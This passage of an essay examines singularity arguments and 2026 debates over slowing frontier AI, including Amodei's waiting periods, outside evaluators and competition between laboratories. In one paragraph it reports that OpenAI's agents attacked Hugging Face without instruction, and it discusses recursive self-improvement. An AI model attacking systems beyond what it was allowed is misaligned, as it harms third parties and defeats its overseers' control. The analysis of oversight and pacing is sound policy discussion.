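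They argue that later writers gave up the mystical language but kept the assumptions. Bostrom, for example, rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts instead. But only 31% of the people invited to the more recent survey replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had organised. The experts' expectations may well have come from the arguments that Bostrom wanted to avoid. The sceptics also place too much trust in the curves they favour. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

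Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who thinks human-level AI is near must assume that technology will keep growing exponentially. Kurzweil does assume this, but Yudkowsky doesn't. He told Horgan that no graph can show how near or far a self-improving AI is. Fisher and Severini's claim that the dispute can't be reduced to empirical questions is also too strong, because researchers can now measure how much AI contributes to AI research, even if the measurements are still poor.

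Their best point is that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors thought it was. Suppose two laboratories would both prefer that neither built a dangerous system, but each would rather build it than let the other have it alone. A laboratory that is certain its rival will go ahead goes ahead too. Vinge's argument from competition then holds because people accept it. But both laboratories could stop if each could check that the other had stopped.

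### The laboratories in 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written about this more than any other laboratory leader, and his essays draw on all three visions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he described humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he contrasts fast AI with slow politics, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Kurzweil had used the same contrast to argue that progress would flow around slow institutions, but Amodei uses it as a warning.

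Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, begins with hopes like Kurzweil's. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and create a world of abundance. He then argues that developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports Amodei's two reasons. Recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic", and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to.

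Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes his hope that these steps could add "an extra year or two". The evaluators matter most for the problem of the two laboratories because they would let each company verify what its rivals do.

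Altman agreed that the industry needs "to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, counts four models released from mid-October to 18 November, and quotes a Google manager who had seen "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in September.

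In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argued that the size of the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about Kurzweil in 2002. But Yudkowsky now concludes that nobody should build superintelligence with current methods, while Amodei concludes that careful companies should continue more slowly.

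According to the new essay, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using any new leading model for research on more capable successors. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile might be a closer match, because they make each round of the reaction longer, as a waiting period does, whereas a control rod makes each round weaker.

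Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h who offers to slow to 50, when the only safe course is to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50. As an illustration, he supposes that it will take six more generations of Claude to get from the start of full self-improvement to a critical level of ability. The table uses his figure of six generations and a training time of three months per model.

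| Waiting period | Status | Increase in the length of a round | Total delay over six generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's own rule | about 15% | 12 weeks |
| 60 days | Lower end of the proposed law | about two thirds | about 12 months |
| 90 days | Upper end of the proposed law | about double the length | about 18 months |

These are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. Anthropic's own rule therefore adds very little time, while the proposed law might add roughly the year or two that Amodei wants.

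Some critics distrust the plan for the reasons that Cascio and Becker gave. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never mentions controlling the officials who would regulate it. He also expects the rules to protect large companies from new competitors. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post, that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The rise fits Le Pogam's suspicion, but investors might just prefer a company that takes fewer risks.

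Vinge thought competition would prevent anyone from stopping, and it remains the hardest problem for the plan. Amodei calls his six-week delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, and insists that a slowdown mustn't let China overtake. Waiting 60 to 90 days for each of six generations could use up that entire lead, unless chip restrictions also slowed the Chinese laboratories or China agreed to wait too.
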